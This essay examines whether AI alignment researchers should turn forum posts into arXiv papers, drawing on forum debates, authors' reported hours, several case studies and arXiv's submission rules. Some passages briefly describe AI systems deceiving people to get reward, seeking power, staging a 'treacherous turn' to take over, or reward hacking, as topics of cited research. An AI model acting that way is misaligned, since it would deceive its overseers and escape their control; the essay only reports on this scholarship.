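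But research is also a public good. If writing the paper means giving up research that would have been worth *K* to other people, publication is worthwhile for the field only when *b* + *B* > *c* + *K*. Authors then publish too little only when other people would gain more from the paper than from the research it displaced (*B* > *K*). Nobody in the thread tried to estimate either quantity, so the public-good argument shows that alignment researchers may publish too little, but not that they do.

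The objector thought private incentives pointed the other way, because grants, jobs and status come from legible signs of progress, which tempts researchers to neglect actual progress. Academics regularly complain that colleagues chase fashionable subjects, exaggerate their originality and split one result into several papers. This describes people who want university jobs, but it fits less well for a researcher whose money and reputation come entirely from people worried about existential risk. The objector recognised that such a researcher might have no incentive to address ML researchers, and Krueger was writing about people in that position.

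The defender also questioned whether the two kinds of communication compete for time as much as the objector assumed. They thought many forum posts were not clear enough even for forum readers, and that an author who wrote better posts could turn them into papers with much less extra work. Many authors have also never written a paper, so they would have to learn how from scratch and may never acquire the skill. The defender thought more experienced members of the community could help them learn.

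Others hoped to relieve researchers of this work altogether. One suggested paying somebody to contact authors, convert their posts and submit them, since one specialist would do this faster than a hundred researchers each learning the procedure. A freelancer can handle the layout, but comparing the work with earlier research is harder to delegate, and Krueger's supporters valued papers largely for that comparison. Some of this work may be getting easier. *An alignment journal coming soon* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026) describes plans for a new journal that would use language models to flag checkable errors and prepare articles in several formats.

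The two sides disagreed less about arXiv than about conferences. The objector's estimate that research time would be halved was about getting papers through peer review, and they called posting a paper on arXiv without peer review a great choice in some cases. The defender endorsed starting with arXiv because it gives authors many of the benefits without the effort of review. The argument about lost research time therefore applies more strongly to Krueger's advice to publish in ML venues than to JanB's proposal.

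### Work that fits no field

A participant in the EA Forum debate thought that very little of the writing there or on LessWrong would fit easily into an existing scientific field. An author whose work lies between philosophy, mathematics and machine learning may have to remove parts of it before reviewers in any one field recognise it as relevant. Krueger had answered a similar worry by saying that his point was not specific to ML, and that it would usually be worth engaging with whichever academic community the work could suit, but this helps only if such a community exists.

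MacKinlay and Riedel's Alignment Journal gives priority to research that needs a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but has little chance at an ML conference, for example because it does not improve a score on an accepted benchmark. A reader asked whether the journal would accept very speculative philosophy, but admitted that reviewers would find it especially hard to judge. The reply was that the journal can only review a field well if it has a good editor for that field, and that even a slight appearance of softness could hurt a new journal. The journal has begun to invite selected submissions and plans to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

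arXiv is more accommodating than a conference in this respect, because its authors do not have to impress reviewers or beat a benchmark. The pressure on their choice of topic is correspondingly weaker. It does not disappear, since an author who wants ML researchers to cite a preprint still has a reason to write about what they already study.

The exchange on the EA Forum ended in a compromise. If research does not fit an established field, its author should write a post. If it does fit, the author should weigh the benefits of a paper against the extra effort, including the benefit that they are likely to find mistakes while writing it.

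### Comments and reviewers

The neuroscientist who had recently moved to LessWrong argued that journals should become more like the Alignment Forum. Forum readers discuss posts in public, so the public sees far more analysis in the same time than it does for journal articles, which experts discuss in private. Tags could separate rigorous work from quick ideas. According to this commenter, someone had proposed a similar system for neuroscience in about 2003, partly to give reviewers credit, but the field's habits had prevented it.

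Academic review also has problems. Transformer reports that overworked computer scientists increasingly have ChatGPT do their reviews, so often that the ICML conference condemned the practice on its ethics page. A forum author who gets a careful comment from a specialist within a day may well be better off than one who gets such a review.

Most authors cannot count on getting a thorough review. In April 2026 the planners of the Alignment Journal described feedback on preprints, technical reports and the Alignment Forum as "extremely uneven and illegible". A few works attract deep scrutiny, but only the most popular can expect it from experts, and universities give experts little credit for the time they spend on it. The journal would probably pay $500 to $2,000 for a review and publish a reviewer's summary alongside each accepted paper, describing the paper's strengths, weaknesses and suitable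 readers. The planners are promoting an alternative to the forum, but they also know it firsthand and post their plans there.

*Why you should publish your research in academic fashion* (Waschke-Wischedag, 2023), a post on the EA Forum, described journal review as free expert feedback that forum authors turn down. Waschke-Wischedag argued that many economists would have rejected an influential post about what interest rates imply about the arrival of human-level AI, because central banks largely control those rates. Since journals require time and money, the article recommended preprint servers such as arXiv as an alternative. Preprints avoid the delay by skipping review, so their authors do not get the feedback.

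The speed of forum comments is hardly an argument against posting to arXiv, because an author can post on the forum first, revise in response to comments and submit the improved version as a preprint.

### Who would read the paper

JanB had argued that posting to arXiv would bring more readers. One participant in the EA Forum debate disagreed, estimating that a high-effort forum post gets about ten times as many readers as an academic paper that takes the same effort. This person also thought that almost nobody searches academic databases and that even researchers mostly use ordinary Google.

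Several researchers disputed the claim about searching. One said they use Google for the basics of a subject and Google Scholar for serious research in an established field, then follow the citations from there. Waschke-Wischedag named other tools that researchers use, including Scopus and Elicit, and said none of them returned forum posts. These researchers had chosen to join a discussion about academic publishing, so they may search more diligently than their colleagues, but their accounts disprove "almost nobody" for at least some kinds of work.

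In another reply, a commenter estimated how many people read a paper. They put the average peer-reviewed paper at about 30 citations and said that sites where academics share papers, such as ResearchGate, show ten to a hundred times as many reads as citations, which gives 300 to 3,000 reads. That range is probably too high for a typical paper, because a few famous papers raise the average and a read on such a site may be only a glance.

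A better reply was that authors can put a paper on arXiv and link to it from the forum, which gives them both the forum's readers and a place in academic search results. The sceptic answered that link posts lose about 80 per cent of their readers, especially when they lead to a long PDF that is hard to read on a phone. The sceptic gave no data for this figure, but the problem is plausible. It mainly affects posts that contain little more than a link, so authors who also put the full text or a readable summary on the forum should lose far fewer readers.

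One of the academics argued that a leading expert's attention does more for a piece of research than an average LessWrong user's, and that very few subjects have their leading experts on these forums. The objector to *Publish or perish* agreed that experts matter, but seeks them out without publishing papers. This researcher writes some posts specifically for neuroscientists, without alignment jargon, and emails scientists for comments before posting about their work. They also email questions about papers and look for excuses to contact the few neuroscientists whose work is most relevant. One critic pointed out that the objector has a PhD, and that early-career researchers without one may struggle to be heard without a publication record.

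The objector then argued that anyone who can write an ML paper can also write a blog post in ML vocabulary, which would take far less work and have a comparable chance of reaching ML researchers. At least one research team has written separate posts for the two audiences. People involved with MONA, a paper on reward hacking, recalled a LessWrong post for safety specialists and a Medium post for ML researchers with some interest in the subject. If blog posts in ML vocabulary do as well as papers, the main obstacle is the forum's vocabulary rather than its format, and writing papers for arXiv is an unnecessarily laborious way to overcome it.

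Some anecdotal evidence suggests that who makes the argument also matters. A participant in an older EA Forum discussion had dismissed Eliezer Yudkowsky's ideas for years because his style made them seem glib and cranky, and took the risks from AI seriously only when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about them. The discussion's opening post credited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* with more influence than dozens of papers would have had. An academic's reputation may help even when a paper is not the most effective format.

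Aubrey de Grey is the opposite case, an outsider whom specialists took seriously because of a preprint. Waschke-Wischedag described how de Grey, who is not a professional mathematician, posted a short paper on arXiv that set off a great deal of further research. The paper concerned how many colours it takes to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. Mathematicians can check such a proof whoever wrote it. Much alignment writing contains no proof or experiment that a stranger could check in the same way, so readers have to rely more on the author's reputation.

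Writing can also be influential without being cited, as a dispute about the economist Robin Hanson showed. Hanson has about 100 academic publications, two books and some 3,000 blog posts. When asked which would be his biggest contribution, a long-time reader chose the blog posts without hesitation and doubted that one in a hundred of the people Hanson had influenced could name his first article on prediction markets. Hanson has warned, however, that amateurs tend to lose an early lead because they rely on informal conversation and the consensus of fellow enthusiasts. His own output suggests that the choice between blogging and academic publishing is less stark than the dispute implied.

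Some people in the alignment community object to spreading certain ideas because ML researchers could use them to build more powerful systems sooner. A commenter on JanB's proposal mentioned reports whose authors do not publicise them for this reason, and another writer urged people to post no AI research at all. Someone else considered the danger of publishing on arXiv negligible. For research that is already on a public forum, the added danger comes entirely from new readers, so the objection is stronger the more of them a preprint attracts and has little force if it attracts none.

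### What each side predicts

Neither JanB and Krueger nor their critics named a number that would prove them wrong, but the two sides' arguments lead to different expectations.

| What to look at | If the advocates are right | If the critics are right |
|---|---|---|
| Citations after conversion | They rise, and many come from ML authors outside the alignment community | They stay low, or come mainly from people who already knew the post |
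| Posts without a paper version | ML papers rarely cite them, even when they are relevant | Their ideas still reach ML researchers through colleagues and direct contact, often without a citation |
| Number and kind of readers | More ML researchers read the work, even if the forum audience shrinks | Papers lose forum readers and gain few specialists |
| Same content as a paper and as a plain blog post | ML researchers prefer the paper or trust it more | They respond about equally well to both |
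| Cost to the author | Moderate, and lower with practice or outside help | High enough to displace a large share of research |

The first row is the easiest to check, but it is also the easiest to misread. JanB recommended converting only the posts most suitable for a wider audience, and those would probably have attracted more citations in any format. A gap in citations between converted and unconverted posts could therefore be a selection effect, caused by which posts the authors chose to convert. Comparing the same work before and after conversion would remove much of this effect, but the paper often contains new material, and some citations would have come with time anyway.

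A low citation count would not prove the critics right either. JanB's loop is consistent with most preprints going unnoticed while a few do very well, though authors deciding whether to convert a post would want to know how the typical one fares. Citations also don't measure the research that an author gave up to write the paper. The best available evidence on that is what authors recorded about their own time.

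## Authors' reports of turning posts into papers

Most first-hand accounts of converting posts into papers are in the comments under JanB's proposal. David Manheim, who had co-written several alignment papers, gave three as examples and estimated the hours each had taken. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, reported that arXiv had rejected one of his posts, and later reported a second rejection. Only one figure in the discussion comes from a time log; the others are estimates from memory, mostly by people who thought conversion was a good idea.

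### A taxonomy of Goodhart's law

Scott Garrabrant published *Goodhart Taxonomy* on LessWrong on 30 December 2017. Garrabrant argued that proxies, measures that stand in for what somebody really wants, fail in at least four ways, and illustrated each with basketball. In "regressional" failure, selecting for height also selects for the part of height unrelated to skill. Height helps a player, but the best player was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer would probably be worse. In "causal" failure, someone mistakes a correlation for a cause and takes up basketball in order to grow. In "extremal" failure, the usual link between height and skill no longer holds at the extreme, since the tallest person on record needed leg braces to walk. In "adversarial" failure, players who know that teams choose by height may lie about theirs.

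Manheim, who had also written about Goodhart's law and had discussed it with Garrabrant, pushed for the post to become a paper. The paper was on arXiv within three months. In MIRI's *New paper* (2018), Garrabrant credited Manheim with helping to write up the taxonomy in more detail.

Manheim estimated that the post took well under 300 hours of direct work, plus perhaps fifty for the comments and discussion around it. Turning it into a paper took about another hundred hours, shared between the two authors and the people who edited and proofread. They spent that time covering points where Manheim disagreed with the post, writing in LaTeX, drawing diagrams and polishing. The post meets Dan Hendrycks's 300-hour bar for arXiv only if the count includes earlier thinking and conversation, which Manheim put at much more than that.

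Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, replaced the basketball example with a general model. A regulator wants states of the world *s* with a high value of a goal *G(s)*, but can observe only a metric *M(s)*, so it permits every state in which *M(s)* meets a threshold, *M(s)* ≥ *c*. In the regressional case, *M* is *G* plus random noise. When the threshold is high, the states that pass tend to have both a high *G* and large positive noise, so their *G* is predictably lower than their *M*.

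The post already had short mathematical models for each type. The authors put these in a common form and divided three of the four types further. Extremal failures can happen because a simplified model fits only the ordinary range, as when someone fits a low-degree polynomial to a curve that bends outside that range, or because the relationship itself changes, as with wind speed above a certain height. Causal failures are divided by where the regulator intervenes. For example, a teacher who trains general test-taking skills acts on a shared cause of two test scores, while a teacher who alters the grades acts only on the metric.

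The paper leaves out the advice that ended each part of Garrabrant's post on how to avoid the failure, which an engineer might have found the most useful part. He had suggested, for example, choosing an option that scores well on the proxy but not so well that it lies far outside the conditions in which the proxy was learned. For adversarial failures he offered one idea, with the warning that it was "just all I have". The authors also dropped two examples familiar mainly to forum readers, the "treacherous turn" (an AI system that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over) and a problem with an idealised method of prediction. They wrote instead about regulators, incentives and colonial officials whose payments for dead cobras led people to farm them, in vocabulary that would suit an economist at least as well as an ML researcher.

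The paper's reference list includes two forum posts, Garrabrant's and one from LessWrong on why the highest scorers on one measure are rarely the highest on a related one. Manheim later pointed to the paper when replying to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a post that raised problems with the scheme. He said the paper had clarified several sub-cases and contained an open acknowledgement that the adversarial type needed more work.

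No journal reviewed the paper. In its fourth version, from February 2019, the authors model someone who games the regulator by choosing the metric *M*ₐ = *G*ₐ · *X*, where *G*ₐ is that person's own goal and *X* is the noise in the regulator's metric. They write that *M*ₐ and *G*ₐ are uncorrelated over all states if *X* is normal with mean *µ*. But when *X* is independent of *G*ₐ, the covariance of *M*ₐ and *G*ₐ is *µ* · Var(*G*ₐ), so they are uncorrelated only if *µ* is zero. A referee might have caught this error, which does not affect the taxonomy.

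In 2022 Manheim counted 7 citations in the paper's first year and 50 since, and called the exposure "very worthwhile". After the first year, the paper averaged about 15 citations a year, roughly double the initial rate. The increase fits JanB's idea that citations attract more citations, though the field was also growing. Manheim did not say how many of the citing authors came from outside the alignment community.

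### The case for agent foundations

Manheim also encouraged Issa Rice to turn an Alignment Forum post into a paper. The post was about MIRI's work on "highly reliable agent designs" (HRAD), roughly what others call agent foundations, and the disagreement over whether that work would make AI systems safer. In *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, Rice complained that it was not even clear what people disagreed about, and sorted the debate into several possible "worlds".

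Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, turned the worlds into four named arguments:

- Incidental utility: HRAD research helps somewhat with safety, whether or not it is the most important kind of work.
- Deconfusion: nobody can align advanced AI without first becoming less confused about what agents are.
- Precise specification: a precise theory of agency would let people build at least one system that they understand and can align.
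- Prediction: such a theory would let people predict how any AI system will behave, including one that somebody else built by opaque methods.

The last two arguments, precise specification and prediction, are easy to confuse, and the authors used logical notation to distinguish them. Let *P(x)* mean that people can understand and predict the behaviour of system *x*. Precise specification needs a theory for which some *x* satisfies *P(x)*, while prediction needs a theory for which every *x* does, which is a much stronger requirement.

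Rice and Manheim also explained the forum's informal terms. Rohin Shah had objected that imprecise theories cannot support anything "2+ levels above" them. In a reply to Rice's post, he explained that the thought "we could just unplug" the machine is directly about safety, and so only one level from real systems, whereas most HRAD work seemed to him further away. For readers who had not followed the argument, Rice and Manheim added a section on background and jargon. It defines a "precise" theory as one that can support two or more levels of abstraction and an "imprecise" theory as one that can support at most one, and illustrates the distinction with economists' attempts to derive inflation and recessions from individual preferences. They also drew a map of approaches to AI safety, cited forum comments by author and year, and moved longer quotations to an appendix.

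Rice guessed that the post had taken less than 20 hours to write, not counting the reading and thinking, most of which happened while Rice worked on another project. Rice then logged 89 hours turning it into a paper. Manheim thought he had probably spent another 20 to 60 hours on the paper, and the total of up to about 150 hours surprised him.

Manheim considered the additional writing, the figures and the citations substantial improvements. He saw no such value in adopting a more scholarly style or struggling with LaTeX margins and diagram code, which he said took up some of the conversion time, though he did not estimate how much. Much of what he valued also made the paper easier for outsiders to follow. The definitions and the references to economics and computer science could have gone into a revised forum post, but neither author had written them until they decided to write a paper.

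Rice introduced the paper, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, in a LessWrong post of the same title, describing it as a revised and expanded version of an earlier post. Manheim said the paper got less attention than more technical papers, but thought it was worthwhile because it gave people a more authoritative reference for the arguments.

### A project report with screenshots

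Manheim's third example, much larger than the others, was a project to map the main disagreements over catastrophic risk from AI and how they depend on one another. He introduced a series of Alignment Forum posts about it in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, written under his forum name (Davidmanheim, 2021). The project built on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Shah. Its members wanted to turn the map into software in which users could enter their own probabilities.

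The team then paid an editor to compile the posts into a single report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). Manheim estimated that the project had taken at least 1,000 hours and probably closer to 3,000, including the writing. The compilation cost a couple of thousand dollars, which he thought paid for a few dozen hours of work. arXiv accepted the report even though its text had not been converted to LaTeX and its diagrams were screenshots.

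Manheim said that Google had not yet indexed any citations of the MTAIR report or of his agent foundations paper with Rice. He remembered both as appearing on arXiv the year before, but the paper dates from January 2022 and the report from 19 June 2022, about two months before JanB's proposal. Most papers have few citations so soon, so the lack of them is very little evidence about whether either conversion worked.

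Manheim had also posted to arXiv a paper on "dynamic safety envelopes" that had never been a forum post. He called it poorly researched and later realised that work by Paul Christiano and others had already superseded it. In retrospect he thought it should not have been on arXiv, but the moderators had accepted it without difficulty.

### Two rejections and a rewrite

Nanda's post was about "grokking". Kolber (2025), in *Grokking*, a set of course slides from Heidelberg University, describes this as generalisation that comes long after a model has reached perfect accuracy on its training data. For example, a small network learning arithmetic may first memorise the sums it has seen and get new ones wrong. After much more training, it suddenly gets the new ones right.

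Nanda wanted to know what such a network had learned. He trained a one-layer transformer, a very small relative of the networks behind chatbots, to add numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. By examining its weights he found that it treated addition as rotation around a circle. The network represents each number *x* by the cosine and sine of *wx*, where *w* is a multiple of 2π/113. It then combines two numbers with an identity that students meet in trigonometry:

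cos(*w*(*x* + *y*)) = cos(*wx*) cos(*wy*) − sin(*wx*) sin(*wy*)

The network scores each possible answer *z* by cos(*w*(*x* + *y* − *z*)), which is highest when *z* is the correct sum. Nanda had not expected this method or done anything to encourage it. He also found that it developed smoothly during training, well before the network's answers to new sums improved. This was evidence against the idea that the network had changed at random until it reached a solution.

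This was experimental ML, the kind of work JanB thought belonged on arXiv. Nanda printed the post to a PDF, a conversion he called very crude, and submitted it. The moderators rejected it as a "Blog post", a content type that arXiv does not accept. Others in the discussion blamed the formatting, since the post already had an introduction and a list of contributions. One of them added that Tom Dietterich, an arXiv moderator, had apparently thought well of the content.

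Nanda then paid someone about $200 to put the post into LaTeX. The moderators rejected that version too, without giving a reason. He gave up for the time being and said the experience counted against the claim that posting to arXiv is easy, though it might still be worth the effort. The second rejection weakens the theory that layout alone was the problem. The writing may still have been a problem, because converting a post to LaTeX doesn't necessarily change its style.

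The next version was a different piece of writing, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in arXiv's machine-learning section on 12 January 2023. The ICLR conference accepted it that year, and the programme lists it among the top 25 per cent, with an oral presentation. A note at the top of the forum post now directs readers to the paper, described there as a significantly updated version.

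Nanda had presented the post as an independent research project, and it seems to cover everything he had found. His most important claim was that grokking is closely related to "phase changes", sudden improvements during training. He explored this in several small tasks, including five-digit addition, and defined a phase change in an "I know it when I see it" style. He labelled some sections as speculation and warned that his explanation of grokking could easily be wrong. The technical details were in an interactive code notebook. The post ended with ideas for further research, and Nanda mentioned in the introduction that he was looking to hire an assistant.

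*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* begins with a question that more ML researchers were asking, why abilities sometimes emerge abruptly as models grow or train for longer. The authors proposed looking for "progress measures", quantities that change smoothly beneath the apparent jump, and used modular addition as the case study. They confirmed the algorithm the network had learned by ablation (removing parts of the network's computation to see whether it still works), then used their understanding of it to define measures that move before the jump.

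Much of this was in the post in some form. Nanda had already used "excluded loss", a measure of how much a network's performance depends on the general method instead of memorised answers, to support a claim about grokking. Such measures became the paper's main contribution. He had also mentioned the connection with emergence as one piece of evidence for a speculation, citing an essay by Jacob Steinhardt, who became one of the paper's five authors.

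The text, framing, layout and list of authors all changed between the second rejection and the acceptance, so it is impossible to tell which change satisfied the moderators. A commenter on JanB's proposal claimed that arXiv was especially hostile to independent researchers without a doctorate or a good affiliation, and Nanda's case could be read that way. Manheim replied to the commenter that he had posted papers without an affiliation and had no trouble, although his co-author on the Goodhart paper did list one. ICLR's approval is unlikely to explain the acceptance, which came shortly before the conference published its decision.

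The paper has long been used in teaching. Kolber's slides present it as one of two main papers on grokking, and Peale and Casacuberta (2026), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, presented it to a reading group in February 2026. Both cover the conference paper, not the post. An interpretability reading list on the alignment forums praises its "gorgeous results" but says that nothing important in the subfield has properly built on it. One reader replied that this work had drawn them into interpretability. These examples suggest that people learned from the research and, less strongly, that they extended it.

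### Formatting and export tools

Steven Byrnes's *Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety* is a long series of posts about how an AI system that learned somewhat as the brain does might behave, and how to make one safe. He hired someone to write scripts that turned the series into a PDF with Typst, a newer alternative to LaTeX. arXiv also rejected this submission, without explanation, so he put it on OSF, a site where researchers from any field can share preprints and data.

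Byrnes was reluctant to guess why, but he listed some possible reasons, including the single-column layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, and the content, which contained little mathematics and was "interdisciplinary in a weird way". As an example of the tone, the series explains one technical idea to readers with a background in reinforcement learning, and then again to readers with a "being a human" background. Removing this tone to please a moderator might well make the text harder to read.

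Byrnes said OSF seemed fine. OSF gives his readers a stable document to cite, but the series doesn't appear in arXiv's daily listings or in the newsletters that draw on them. JanB had expected those listings and newsletters to bring many of the extra readers.

Several people hoped that software could convert posts into papers. One of the forum's developers had nearly finished a feature that would export posts as academic-looking PDFs, but ran into a problem and shelved it. The developer said they could probably finish it if enough people wanted it. Another commenter shared a short program that fetched a post's text and passed it to Pandoc, a free document converter. They had used it for about six months, mainly because they liked reading on paper. Others asked for editable LaTeX files as well, and one said they would want to use very different language in a formal paper. Hendrycks doubted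 that automatic export would be viable, because moderators expect a submission to look like a paper from one of the main conferences.

These authors report every combination of format and outcome. arXiv accepted Manheim and Garrabrant's LaTeX paper but rejected Nanda's LaTeX post. It rejected Byrnes's Typst book but accepted the MTAIR report with its screenshots, as well as another commenter's Word document made to look like LaTeX. Good formatting may improve an author's chances, but it was clearly neither necessary nor sufficient. In October 2025, arXiv tightened its written rules on what it accepts, so it might reject the MTAIR report today.

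### From forum report to position paper

JanB had wanted Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) on arXiv. The six-part report argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as people across most tasks, could be an existential threat. It relies mostly on general reasoning about intelligence, goals and agency. Ngo did not convert it for arXiv, and by the time of JanB's proposal he had published a new report on similar questions for a different audience.

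richard_ngo (2022) posted *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* on the EA Forum on 11 August 2022 as a concise introduction for people familiar with machine learning. He aimed to translate earlier arguments into the terms of deep learning by describing an imagined training process for an AGI, a framing he took from a report by Ajeya Cotra. Unlike most authors described so far, who wrote for the forum and adapted the text afterwards, Ngo had ML readers in mind before he posted.

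The first arXiv version followed on 30 August. Ngo kept revising, and *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (2022) reached its eighth version in May 2025. The file grew from 48 to 282 kilobytes, although figures and formatting can account for much of such growth. In December 2022 David Krueger, who would soon publish his own call for academic standards, recommended the paper on Twitter as a well-written, concise ten-page summary of the field's concerns. His praise matters less than a sceptic's would, because he already shared many of those concerns.

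In the forum version, Ngo, who was at OpenAI by the time the work was published at ICLR in 2024, wrote that without substantial action to prevent it, AGIs "will likely" pursue goals that are very undesirable from a human point of view. The conference version, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024), added two co-authors from universities. It argued that systems trained like today's most capable models "could learn" three more specific behaviours: deceiving people to get higher reward, acquiring goals that carry over beyond the situations they were fine-tuned on, and seeking power in pursuit of those goals. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann called it a position paper, which argues for a view instead of reporting new results, and reviewed emerging evidence for each behaviour.

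Each version requires less knowledge of the alignment literature than the one before. The 2020 report discusses what intelligence and agency are, the forum version follows one imagined system through its training, and the conference abstract uses terms familiar to ML researchers, such as "pretrained" and "fine-tuning". The weaker verb may disappoint people who think the danger is likely and want ML researchers to hear that. It also leaves the authors with less to defend, and a sceptical reader can accept that something could happen without accepting a forecast. Ngo has not said how long any of this took.

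Lawrence Chan of Berkeley co-authored both this paper and the one on grokking, so the two ICLR acceptances are not fully independent evidence that rewriting works. In both cases an author from the forum worked with people who knew how to write for the conference, and a forum author who rewrites alone might not do as well. Krueger had recommended hiring such help, but Chan and the other academics were co-authors and could change the argument as well as the prose.

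### What conversion costs

Only Manheim and Rice gave enough information to compare the effort of converting a text with the effort of the earlier work.

| Work | Hours before conversion | Hours of conversion | Conversion as a multiple of earlier hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart's law | Under 300 for the post, about 50 for discussion | About 100 | At least 0.3 |
| Agent foundations | Under 20 | 109 to 149 | At least 5.5 to 7.5 |
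| MTAIR report | 1,000 to 3,000 | A few dozen | About 0.01 to 0.05 |

The figures for the agent foundations paper are the sum of Manheim's 20 to 60 hours and Rice's 89, divided by 20. The post took less than 20 hours, so the true multiples are a little higher. By the same method, Rice's share of the conversion took at least four and a half times as long as writing the post.

These multiples overstate the relative time spent on conversion in one respect. Rice left the reading and thinking out of the 20 hours, while the conversion included a good deal of new thinking. If the initial reading and thinking had taken 100 hours, for example, the conversion would have taken about as long as the original work, or slightly longer. The MTAIR estimate includes everything the team did, so the figures in the table's first column are not directly comparable.

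The hours spent on conversion vary much less than the multiples. They range from a few dozen to about 150, although the projects differ in size by a factor of fifty or more. Authors would probably plan better by expecting several weeks of work, or about one week if the text is already close to a report, than by multiplying the time the post took.

Rice's log also provides a check on Manheim's memory. Before Rice replied, Manheim had guessed that the post took up to 50 hours and the conversion perhaps 100. The first guess was at least two and a half times too high, and the second was between 8 and 33 per cent too low, even though he had shared in the work and the paper was less than a year old. His estimate of 100 hours for the Goodhart paper concerns work from four years earlier, so the true figure could easily be 50 per cent higher.

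The authors who reported may also not be representative. Manheim co-wrote or led all three projects in the table and had argued for turning two of the posts into papers, so he had some reason to think the time well spent. Any authors who spent 100 hours on a preprint that nobody read had less reason to join a discussion in favour of preprints. Nanda and Byrnes are more convincing on the difficulties, since neither objected to papers in principle and both paid for help before arXiv turned them down. But their two cases don't show how often arXiv rejects converted posts, because nobody has counted the submissions.

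The reported hours help to explain why people disagreed so strongly about how much time publishing takes. If Rice had converted every 20-hour post in the same way, the conversions would have taken about 85 per cent of the combined time spent on posts and papers. For the MTAIR team, writing the report added little time to a project that had already taken thousands of hours. People who mostly write short posts and people who run long projects could therefore both be right about how publishing would affect their own research.

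## What arXiv accepts, and the stricter rules since October 2025

arXiv can reject a forum post no matter how long its author spent converting it into a paper, as it did with Nanda's grokking post and Byrnes's series on brain-like AGI. Since October 2025, it has also required surveys and position papers in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere first. Several of the forum reports that JanB most wanted to see on arXiv would now fall under that rule.

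### From account to announcement

A newcomer registers an account and finds an endorser for the category they want to submit to. An endorser needs a certain number of papers in the same group of subjects, submitted between three months and five years ago. arXiv sets the number so that most scientists who have been active in their field for a few years qualify. It asks endorsers to know the author or look at the paper, and to refuse people who don't know the basic facts of the field or whose work is unconnected to current research in it. Authors who know nobody suitable can look for an endorser among the people their paper cites, but this doesn't work for a forum post without a reference list.

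The author then uploads the files, chooses a main category and gives arXiv an irrevocable licence to distribute the work. According to arXiv's *Submission Guidelines*, authors should submit their own papers, and third parties may do so only under limited conditions. A specialist paid to convert other people's posts could prepare the files, but each author would normally have to submit the paper personally and, if new to arXiv, find an endorser. Authors can also make only two new submissions a month, so someone with sixty old posts worth converting would need two and a half years to submit them all.

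Next, volunteer moderators check the paper, and they can hold it for longer, move it to another category or decline it. If they raise no problem, a submission that arrives by 14:00 Eastern time generally appears in arXiv's next scheduled announcement, at 20:00. As *Availability of submissions* explains, arXiv assigns a paper's identifier only when it announces the paper, and cannot backdate it. An author whose paper is on hold therefore has no arXiv reference to share, whereas a forum post has a web address as soon as it is published.

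An announced paper is permanent. Authors can replace it with a corrected version, but arXiv considers requests to remove a paper only if the submitter had no legal right to grant the licence. People who use a forum to try out ideas they may later regret should probably wait before turning them into arXiv papers.

Authors can appeal a refusal, but arXiv sometimes requires acceptance by a conventional journal before it will consider the appeal. Its decision on the appeal is final and comes without feedback. arXiv also warns people whose work it has delayed or declined to expect closer scrutiny of later papers, so uploading a printed-out post to see what happens can affect future submissions. Nanda's second version may have met this scrutiny, though only the moderators would know.

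### What the moderators look for

arXiv expects a paper to be self-contained, with properly prepared sections, figures and references, professional language and a fairly neutral tone. Authors should leave out personal remarks that have nothing to do with the research. Many forum posts fail on several of these points, because they depend on earlier posts for their definitions and open with a paragraph about the author's state of mind. A careful rewrite can fix all of this.

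*Policies for specific content types* lists work that arXiv usually declines, including opinion pieces, proposals for future research, workshop summaries, undergraduate research and very short work. The list doesn't mention blog posts, although the moderators called Nanda's first version one. Moderators can also decline other work that they consider unoriginal or of too little interest to researchers.

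Two of the submission types arXiv accepts could suit forum authors. The first is whole books, if they are self-contained and contain new results or a current review of research. arXiv prefers a single manuscript when one person wrote all the chapters. A long sequence of posts by one author might qualify as a book, though Byrnes submitted his series as one document without success. The second type is comments on other papers, which don't have to be complete papers. A forum post that criticises an ML paper could become a comment, but the paper it criticises must, with rare exceptions, also be on arXiv. This excludes most of what forum users write about one another's posts.

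The rules do not specify how long the work should have taken. As a rule of thumb, Hendrycks advised generally keeping posts that took less than 300 hours off arXiv, to protect the field's standing with the moderators. In practice, the moderators did not hold authors to that threshold. Rice and Manheim spent at most about 170 hours on their post and paper together, not counting the reading and thinking before the post, and Manheim had no difficulty posting a paper that he later considered poor. Hendrycks could still be right about what authors should submit, especially now that moderators have far more papers to deal with than in 2022.

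### Choosing a category

An experiment on a neural network normally belongs in Machine Learning (cs.LG), because its methods and results are about how models learn. An essay on whether advanced AI might escape human control contains no training run and is about what the technology could do to people, so it tends to go to Computers and Society (cs.CY), which covers the social effects, ethics and regulation of computing. Some conceptual work goes to Artificial Intelligence (cs.AI) instead. Authors choose a category when they submit, but moderators can change it.

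arXiv sends out each category's new papers in a separate mailing, so an ML researcher who follows only cs.LG will not see an essay that appears only in cs.CY. Authors can ask to cross-list a paper, which adds it to a second category's listing and mailing, but moderators can remove a cross-listing that they think doesn't fit.

JanB's argument about feeds is therefore weaker for essays than for experiments. An essay in cs.CY gets the same advantage in Google Scholar and is as respectable to cite, but it may not appear in the daily list that ML researchers read. Its author has more reason to explain its relevance to machine learning, both to justify the cross-listing and to persuade people to open it.

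### Surveys and position papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would accept review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. The rule covers cs.LG, cs.AI and cs.CY, which are all in that section. Authors must submit proof of acceptance, and papers without it will probably be rejected, The Decoder reported. Review at a conference workshop is generally not enough, according to a sentence from arXiv that a commenter quoted in an online discussion started by dw64 (2025).

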